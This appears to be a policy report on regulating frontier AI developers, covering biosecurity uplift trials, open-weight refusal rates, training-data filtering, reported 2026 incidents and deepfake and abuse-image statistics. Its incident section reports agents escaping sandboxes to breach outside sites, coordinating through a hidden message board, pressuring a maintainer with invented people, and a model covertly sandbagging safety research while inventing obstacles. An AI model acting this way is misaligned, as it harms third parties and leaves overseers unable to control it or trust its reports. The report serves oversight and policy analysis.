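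On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and expert virologists without it 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices look somewhat better by comparison. The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's, because only 47 participants were randomly assigned to one condition, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

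AI gave novices no advantage on one long virology problem, where those without it scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this problem, and much of the models' usual value may come from finding and explaining the right source. Some refusals and an error in the instructions also affected this test.

Planning an attack is closer to misuse than answering questions is. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes an Amazon study in which participants planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They had a little relevant education but not a degree. Some used a model from the start, some worked without one, and some wrote a plan on their own and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing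 which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological attacks.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can answer a question correctly while its user fails to ask the right question, spot a wrong answer or carry out the advice. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial.

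### How long the results stay valid

A null result tells us less about current models as models improve. Hong and colleagues' trial gives reasonable evidence that the closed models of mid-2025 did not greatly improve a novice's chances of success in the laboratory, but it can't rule out a large benefit from the models of late 2026. A positive result stays relevant for longer, because a better model with the same safeguards is unlikely to help less. The improvement that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore probably a minimum for today's models.

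Both trials are more relevant to open-weight models now than when they began. Open-weight models have since passed GPT-5, which was added to the laboratory trial partway through, in general ability, and one that fits on a home graphics card has roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability only roughly predicts ability in biology, but a novice can probably now download a model about as helpful as the ones the participants used. Because the laboratory trial lacked safety filters, its conditions were closer to using a downloaded model than to using the services that companies sell.

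Trials are also slow compared with the spread of capabilities. Hong and colleagues started their trial in late June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, nearly eight months later. Open-weight models lag closed ones by about six to eight months in general ability. If a similar trial began on the day a closed model was released, its results would appear at about the time anyone could download an equally capable open-weight model. To give governments useful warning, a covered developer would have to start the trial before release or share early results.

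### How often GLM-5.2 refuses

Refusals by covered developers' models reduce risk more if open-weight models are less capable or also refuse. The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, compared the model's capabilities and refusals with those of leading American models.

GLM-5.2 was close to the American models on general science. CAISI found that it correctly answered 91% of a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and a little below GPT-5.5's 95.5%. On harder scientific reasoning it scored 74.5%, compared with 79% to 83% for the American models. CAISI reported no separate score for biology, so these results can't establish how much the model would help with a pathogen.

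The gap in refusals was larger. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten practical tasks in which CAISI asked it to turn software flaws into attacks.

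CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run on a user's own machine. The results therefore reflect differences in how people access the models as well as differences between the models themselves. The comparison is fair for this purpose, because an attacker would face the same differences. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into a model, so the refusal rates apply only to users who leave those safeguards in place.

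The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests by SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

However, safeguards vary among closed models. The same article reports that another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of prompts that could each defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across many topics. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. An attacker turned away by one company may not need an open-weight model if another covered developer's safeguards are weak. Rules on the largest developers could close that route, but until they do, attackers may turn to poorly safeguarded closed models as well as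 open-weight ones.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer that can't control its model after release might try to keep it from learning dangerous material. Moonshot tried this with hacking. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

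The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier model, so it is a weak safeguard. The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model presumably kept what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking also relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve.

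Biology might be easier to filter, because some of the danger lies in specialised facts that most users never need. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests of knowledge about those threats, but equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text far better than models whose safeguards were added after the initial training.

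The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Current models routinely search the web, so filtering protects best when the information is hard to find. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has over 400 times as many parameters and may be able to work out some of what filtering removed. Filtering would deny the same knowledge to vaccine researchers who rely on open-weight models, unless the developer also kept an unfiltered version for approved users.

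Even so, filtering is one of the few precautions that still work after a model's weights are released. Developers have to filter the data before training, which makes filtering a natural subject for regulation, but a law would need a low threshold to cover the relevant companies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters that the company pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

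### From a good answer to an attack

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention, then combine the separate tasks into one project and find a way to release the result. The trial also did not measure intent. Its participants were paid volunteers, and very few people want to start a pandemic.

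A modest benefit at each step of an attack can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has six independent steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all six is 0.3⁶, or about one in 1,400. If AI makes success at every step 1.4 times as likely, the chance rises to 0.42⁶, or about one in 180. That is about 7.5 times as high, although almost every attempt still fails.

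If AI helps with five steps, but stricter checks on buyers cut the chance of obtaining materials from 30% to 1%, the overall chance falls to about one in 7,700, well below its level before AI. One strong barrier that AI can't weaken can outweigh its help with the other steps, which is why screening orders for synthetic DNA gets so much attention.

People disagree about how much of a barrier practical skill is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that it is a weak one, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The laboratory trial partly supports this. Growing human cells was thought to require hands-on teaching, yet more than half of the 76 novices without AI managed it, and five finished all the core tasks. But the other 71 did not finish them, despite having a stocked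 laboratory and eight weeks of unlimited attempts, so a lack of skill still stops most people.

Current models are also still much better at explaining biology than at directing laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge.

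Someone with a biology degree is much more likely than a novice to be able to supply that hint. AI may therefore first make dangerous those people who have some training, because they can recognise a bad answer and already have laboratory skills. None of the trials described here tested such people on laboratory work. Far more people have studied some biology than have worked with dangerous viruses, so AI could greatly increase the number of capable actors even if complete novices continue to fail.

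AI agents that operate specialised software could widen the group further. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can begin to use biological design tools, which could lower the expertise those tools require. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use agents to test many more designs than before, and that machines may eventually do the laboratory work as well.

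Automated laboratories would remove the practical barrier for anyone able to use them. If an attacker had to hire one from a company, the company could check its customers and their orders, whichever model had written the instructions. The danger would be harder to contain if attackers could afford to buy the equipment. Reliable advice from a downloaded model, easily obtained materials and a machine to do the bench work would together make a biological attack possible for many people, and a rule on the largest AI developers would affect only the advice.

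## Incidents at the largest developers

Some dangers begin inside a large developer before anyone outside has the model, unlike biological attacks, where the attacker can choose among many models. The case for worrying about these internal dangers was mostly theoretical until 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

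### Dangers that begin inside a company

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The danger usually appears inside the company first, because the newest models run there before release, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined an early form of this danger, rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

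Theft of unreleased weights is another danger that only a leading developer faces. The thief gets the model's capabilities immediately, without paying to train it, and can run it without the developer's filters. A criminal gang could rent enough machines to run some copies for hacking, while a government with its own data centres could use thousands of copies for research.

The danger of a seizure of power comes from the people who control the strongest AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside a developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, which might persist in the later models it helps to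 build. Or a small group could keep the best hacking and planning abilities for itself. There is no known case of any of this, so the argument rests on who would have the opportunity, mainly the leaders of a few companies and the governments with power over them.

### Agents that broke into other systems

The best-documented case of 2026 began when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a shared software service into a message board and a route to the internet, then searched other companies' machines for the test's answers. In July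 they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The test encouraged this. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. Earlier training had also rewarded some elaborate cheating. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to obstruct the others.

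OpenAI missed several chances to stop the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the shared service failed in early July, the staff who handled the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

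OpenAI also found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The danger was therefore greatest in a setting customers never see. The agents later also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no theft of model weights, but a company whose agents can take over a cluster by accident may also struggle to keep out a skilled spy.

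A permissive hacking test explains only some of what OpenAI's agents did. In May, some of them infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the site stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on four more attempts in May and June, all during ordinary data gathering. When a site blocked the agents, they looked for another way in. One attempt reached unpublished Australian health-spending statistics, though the authorities have found no evidence that it exposed patients' records.

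Meta's case was smaller. An outside company, Irregular, was testing the hacking ability of Muse Spark 1.1 and accidentally left the model with internet access. The model exploited a flaw in another company's service and, as MacCarthy describes, altered that company's internal systems. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reports that Meta blamed Irregular's mistake. That mistake explains how the model got online, but the model also went beyond its task by attacking an uninvolved company.

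The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar incidents with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, for which the institute allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that the agent did not escape from its test environment, since it had been given internet access.

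It is unclear whether the agent treated these people as real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were part of a test is therefore a poor excuse for the attacks, and its written reasoning is a less reliable guide for anyone monitoring it.

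### Problems that did not involve a break-in

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the clearest case of a large developer finding a problem before release and accepting a commercial cost to avoid it.

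An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, underperformed on safety research, a fault that was harder to notice. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched programming tasks, presented either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, and did not tell anyone it was doing worse. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching models to evade monitors, but could not find the exact cause.

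A developer that relies on AI to do its safety research could make slower progress than it thinks because of such a gap, although six percentage points on programming tasks is not a catastrophe. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If a developer's monitors miss a tendency that nobody intended, they also seem unlikely to catch a loyalty that an insider has carefully hidden.

### What the legal duties would have changed

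The table compares these cases with the main duties that laws and bills place on large developers. The entries on incident reports refer to California's SB 53, which was in force throughout.

| Case | Testing | Incident reports | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breaches | The July attack happened during a test | No report required for the July attack | Could have found that monitors were not running |
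| Muse Spark 1.1 | The breach happened during a test | Probably no report required | The outside tester's mistake made the breach possible |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Revealed the behaviour | Probably no report required | Revealed the behaviour, at some risk to outsiders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Stopped the planned release | Nothing to report, since the model stayed unreleased | Could have checked the company's decision |
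| GPT-6 Astra | Revealed the behaviour, but OpenAI published the finding after release | Probably no report required | Could have revealed it if evaluators looked for it |

The reporting duty in California's SB 53 did not cover the July attack because nobody was physically hurt. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" when it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The same condition applies to stolen weights, so if a spy copied an unreleased model, that clause would not require the developer to tell the state. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which GPT-6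 Astra's six-point gap probably doesn't.

A duty to report near misses might have helped. California gives large developers 15 days to report an incident. If that deadline had applied to what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, the state would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Although a report alone would not have stopped the agents, someone at OpenAI would have had to work out what the message board meant in order to write it, which the company failed to do until July.

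Legislators could easily repeat the mistake. Two members of Congress cited the OpenAI case when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of certain serious events only when they happen outside "structured testing", which would exclude the attack its sponsors cited. The EU's AI Act has a related weakness, because its duties apply to models that companies supply in Europe and so fit an internal research model poorly. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53 a year earlier, has asked the state to extend the law to monitoring during training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

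SB 53 covers internal use in one way. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). This is the duty most relevant to a seizure of power, but the company writes the assessment, and a leader who planned to misuse a model could leave out the plan. Companies may also break their commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog's complaint that OpenAI committed to publishing assessments of loss-of-control risk and did not do so for its new models.

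Outside evaluation looks more promising, if the developer cannot choose what the evaluators see. METR had judged small rogue deployments plausible based on what it saw in February and March, and the July agents behaved in much that way. But its review was voluntary. Any company could have withdrawn silently, and METR admits it held back some unflattering claims, partly to protect its working relationships. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. A legal right of access, such as the FRONTIER Act's highest tier might provide, would remove some of these limits.

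More testing also creates more opportunities for an accident. A law that requires developers to have dangerous models tested should therefore require the tester to contain those models, whether the tester is the developer, a small contractor or a government institute. Neither Irregular nor AISI is a large developer, so a rule that covers only large developers would apply to them only through their contracts, if at all.

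Older laws can fill part of the gap. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for failing to build adequate safeguards and alleged at least 80 undisclosed loss-of-control incidents. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that the state based its claims on public nuisance and unfair competition. Such claims do not depend on training compute, so a state could bring them against a small developer too. But they usually come after the damage, and a small company may be unable to pay for the damage its agents cause.

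### How far to trust the record

Nearly all of these cases involve models from three of the largest American developers. This could mean that the danger is concentrated there, or only that those companies test, detect and publish more than others.

Suppose that large developers run 100 times as many risky tests as small ones, and that a breach is equally likely in each test. If half of the large developers' breaches become public but only one in twenty of the small developers' do, the public record will contain 1,000 cases from large developers for every one from a small developer, ten times the true ratio. Most of the danger in this example still comes from the large developers, because they run most of the tests. Readers cannot tell from the record whether large developers' models are any more likely to misbehave in a given test.

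AISI's exercise offers a better comparison because one tester ran all seven models on the same two simulated networks. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. This is some evidence that the behaviour varies greatly between models, but the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in simulated tests of other companies' models.

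At least one open-weight model has reportedly done something similar. MacCarthy writes that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's site. One second-hand report cannot establish how common this is, but it does show that the problem is not limited to closed models or American companies. Moonshot's models probably fall below the American compute threshold, so even a strict reporting duty in the state laws would not have required the company to disclose a similar event in its own laboratories.

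Large developers do not disclose everything either. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for future disclosures, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers found and which suggests that staff already knew. Later that month, the company disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour. OpenAI may therefore be prominent in the record partly because people began to examine it closely after July, and its rivals could have similar cases that nobody has looked for. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models broke their constraints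 in hacking tests, as Alspach (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*.

Victims can detect some breaches without a developer's help. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems, according to KQED, but OpenAI did not say publicly that its models were responsible until five days later. If a small company's agents had done the same and the company had kept quiet, the attack might have been recorded as an ordinary crime. Some unsolved hacking cases could already be unrecognised incidents at developers outside the regulation.

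The cases support the claim that these failures appear first at the largest developers, but give much less reason to think they will stay there. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind in hacking and cheap to run. Anyone who runs a capable model carelessly may soon risk having an agent attack a bystander while pursuing some tedious goal. An accident involving a thousand agents pooling their discoveries will remain harder to repeat, because someone has to pay to run all the agents.

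### How long automated AI research stays concentrated

danielms warns about the most serious version of loss of control, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors. *Trust but Verify* lists this among the problems that California's law does not yet adequately address.

Doing AI research this way takes capable agents, enough chips to run many copies of them, and more chips for the experiments they design. Open-weight models supply capable agents within months, but chips remain scarce, and start-ups such as MiniMax and Z.ai can afford far fewer than the leaders can. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same agent and a tenth as many experiments. danielms's argument that followers lack the compute for runaway self-improvement therefore looks right for now.

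The earlier cost figures give a rough idea of how long this will remain true. If today's leading developers have just enough resources to start such a process, then at those rates a developer with a tenth of their budget could do the same in one to two years, and one with a hundredth in two to three and a half. These rates are for training costs, and the cost of running a whole research programme may fall faster or slower. If the process needs ten times what the leaders have today, all developers, including the leaders, will take longer to be able to start it.

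Automated research could also change the rates. If a leader's agents speed up its own progress, the leader pulls further ahead, and a rule on a handful of companies covers the most advanced work for longer. But agents may also discover much cheaper training methods. Once those methods spread through publications or staff changing jobs, smaller developers will reach the dangerous level sooner than calculated. Theft of weights would have a similar effect if the thief already had plenty of chips, as some governments do.

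Falling costs matter less for the risk of a seizure of power, because that requires an advantage over everyone else. Regulating the largest developers could therefore still reduce that risk even after smaller ones had matched the leaders' 2026 abilities.

No single government can regulate all the companies able to automate AI research. Alibaba and other large Chinese technology groups have far more computing power than the start-ups that publish most open-weight models, and states can build their own data centres. But a government that wanted to bring them under common rules would have only a few counterparts to negotiate with.

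## Who uses open-weight models and where misuse appears

Almost anyone can run a model good enough to write a scam message or fake a nude photograph, whereas very few organisations could automate AI research. Nobody publishes what share of these everyday harms involves the largest developers' models. The nearest substitute is data on ordinary use, and by late 2026 much of that use involved open-weight models.

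### How much use runs on open-weight models

The highest figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to models from dozens of developers. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models processed 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Total traffic rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens between those weeks.

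Token counts measure how much text models process, not how many people use them or for how many tasks. In November, software agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. An agent rereads its files and notes at each step, so the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request that appeared to come from a person. A thousand requests for scam messages, at 3,500 tokens each, would use about as many tokens as 40 average agent requests. Customers also tend to use cheap models for bulk work, and closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform.

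A similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel shows the same trend at a lower level. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, when they accounted for 8.6% of spending. Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers, so the true share was presumably higher.

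Both services attract customers who want to choose among models, and neither counts those who buy directly from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that AI models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 October, but that figure covered only OpenRouter's traffic. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's programming interface was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute that autumn. That is about 320 trillion a week, nearly twice OpenRouter's total, and Google's Gemini app also has more than a billion users.

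Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers now handle similar amounts of traffic. Cloutier and colleagues put the traffic of one such host, Fireworks, at over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that another host, Together AI, claimed more than 400 trillion a month. The two hosts' combined traffic was roughly 53 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than the 46 trillion implied by Google's figure. These are the companies' own numbers. Some of the hosts' traffic may also be counted in the marketplaces' totals, since marketplaces pass requests on to hosts.

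SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 29% used only open models. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 engineers, found that 45% used open-weight models. More than nine in ten of those also used closed models, so fewer than 5% of all respondents used open-weight models alone. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap between the two surveys, because SlashData surveyed developers around the world and found the highest adoption, 89%, in Greater China and East Asia.

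Downloads are the main trace left by people who run models on their own machines. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are small enough to run on many home computers.

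Download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated software tests repeatedly download the same small model, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove duplicates, but even a perfect count would not show what people did with the models. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes agents that people run locally as "a sort of dark matter", a large part of open-model use that analysts have mostly ignored.

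### A few models and a few hosts

Open-weight use is concentrated. One DeepSeek model processed 41 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the week that Chu describes, and the top five models, all Chinese, processed nearly half. Six weeks later, two DeepSeek models held first and second place, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Downloads are even more concentrated. Lambert and Brand found that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026, more than twice as often as the models of the next eight major developers combined.

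A rule that covered five or six publishers of open-weight models could therefore apply to most open-weight use, but most of those publishers are in China. Fireworks and Together AI, which host open-weight models, are American companies, so the US government could regulate them more easily. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them, which would keep much of the traffic on hosts like these.

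The versions people run are much more varied than the original models. Fireworks says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads on its platform rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Williams and colleagues point out that even a legitimate modification can increase risk, and that the original developer can't predict every change others will make. A company that hosts a modified model at least has that model on its own machines.

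Old versions can also stay in use for a long time. Lambert writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that many users set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. A new rule on future releases would not affect these users, including offenders, who need only one model that works.

### Sexual images made without consent

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, provides the best count of downloadable tools for making such images. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-on files that enable an existing image model to depict a particular person. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Of 2,083 deepfake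 models checked more closely, 96% depicted women. Some Civitai models depicted private individuals with small Instagram followings.

Not all of these models were for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to hide sexual purposes. The study covered only downloadable models, so it doesn't measure how many people used closed services instead.

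A rule based on training compute would miss nearly all of this activity. Hawkins and colleagues examined two families of image models in detail, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. Training the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time, according to its model card. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixtieth of the European threshold and a six-hundredth of the American one.

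Hosting sites have more control over the add-on files. All the "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975, so banning a few hundred people might have removed a large share. In the smaller sample, Hugging Face hosted 11 deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion and Civitai hosted 799. Hugging Face bans content that depicts people without their explicit consent, while Civitai's rules were less clear about models of real people. Some of the difference may reflect which site image-makers prefer.

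xAI's Grok, a closed model from a large developer, was involved in the biggest known episode. In late December 2025 the social network X let its users edit photographs with Grok, and many asked it to undress the women in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images* (2026), it estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that around 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The group did not have the users' instructions, so it could not tell how many images depicted real people without their consent.

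X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters then had nine reporters test Grok on photographs of themselves and one another for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok's public account on X no longer produced such pictures in large numbers, but the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused when Reuters tried them.

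The rivals' refusals suggest the problem was avoidable, and a legal duty to refuse the same requests might have prevented most of these images. Many of the users were probably acting on impulse, and someone who types a request under a stranger's photograph will not necessarily install and train an image model when the request fails. But nobody seems to have measured how many users did this, or how many went to "nudify" apps, whose makers are generally far too small for the frontier laws to cover.

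It is very hard to say whether Grok or downloaded models produced more images overall. If one in ten of the 14.9 million Civitai downloads led to a single sexual image, the total would be about 1.5 million, half the estimate for Grok's 11 days. If each download led to ten, the total would be 149 million, about 50 times that estimate. Hawkins and colleagues say the sites cannot supply statistics on the images people make.

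### Child sexual abuse material

The evidence on child abuse material points more clearly to open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders in *Harm without limits* (2026), because the models run on private machines without restrictions or a moderator. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use hosted models such as Grok Imagine, because the companies running those models could trace them. One forum offered 202 custom models in December 2025, including some trained on images of known victims.

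This evidence comes from specialists with unusual access, but it contains no percentages. It also comes largely from offenders who care most about anonymity, and less careful people may use whatever app is most convenient. The Grok estimate of 23,000 apparent images of children is nearly three times the 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that the charity assessed as showing realistic abuse in all of 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because the campaign group counted sexualised images and the charity counted images of abuse. Even so, a large closed service may contribute more than the forum evidence suggests.

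The amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is growing, though the rate is uncertain. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the count depends partly on where the charity's analysts look, and that many more open-source video models became available in 2025. Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery rose much more slowly, from 193 to 491, according to the charity's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

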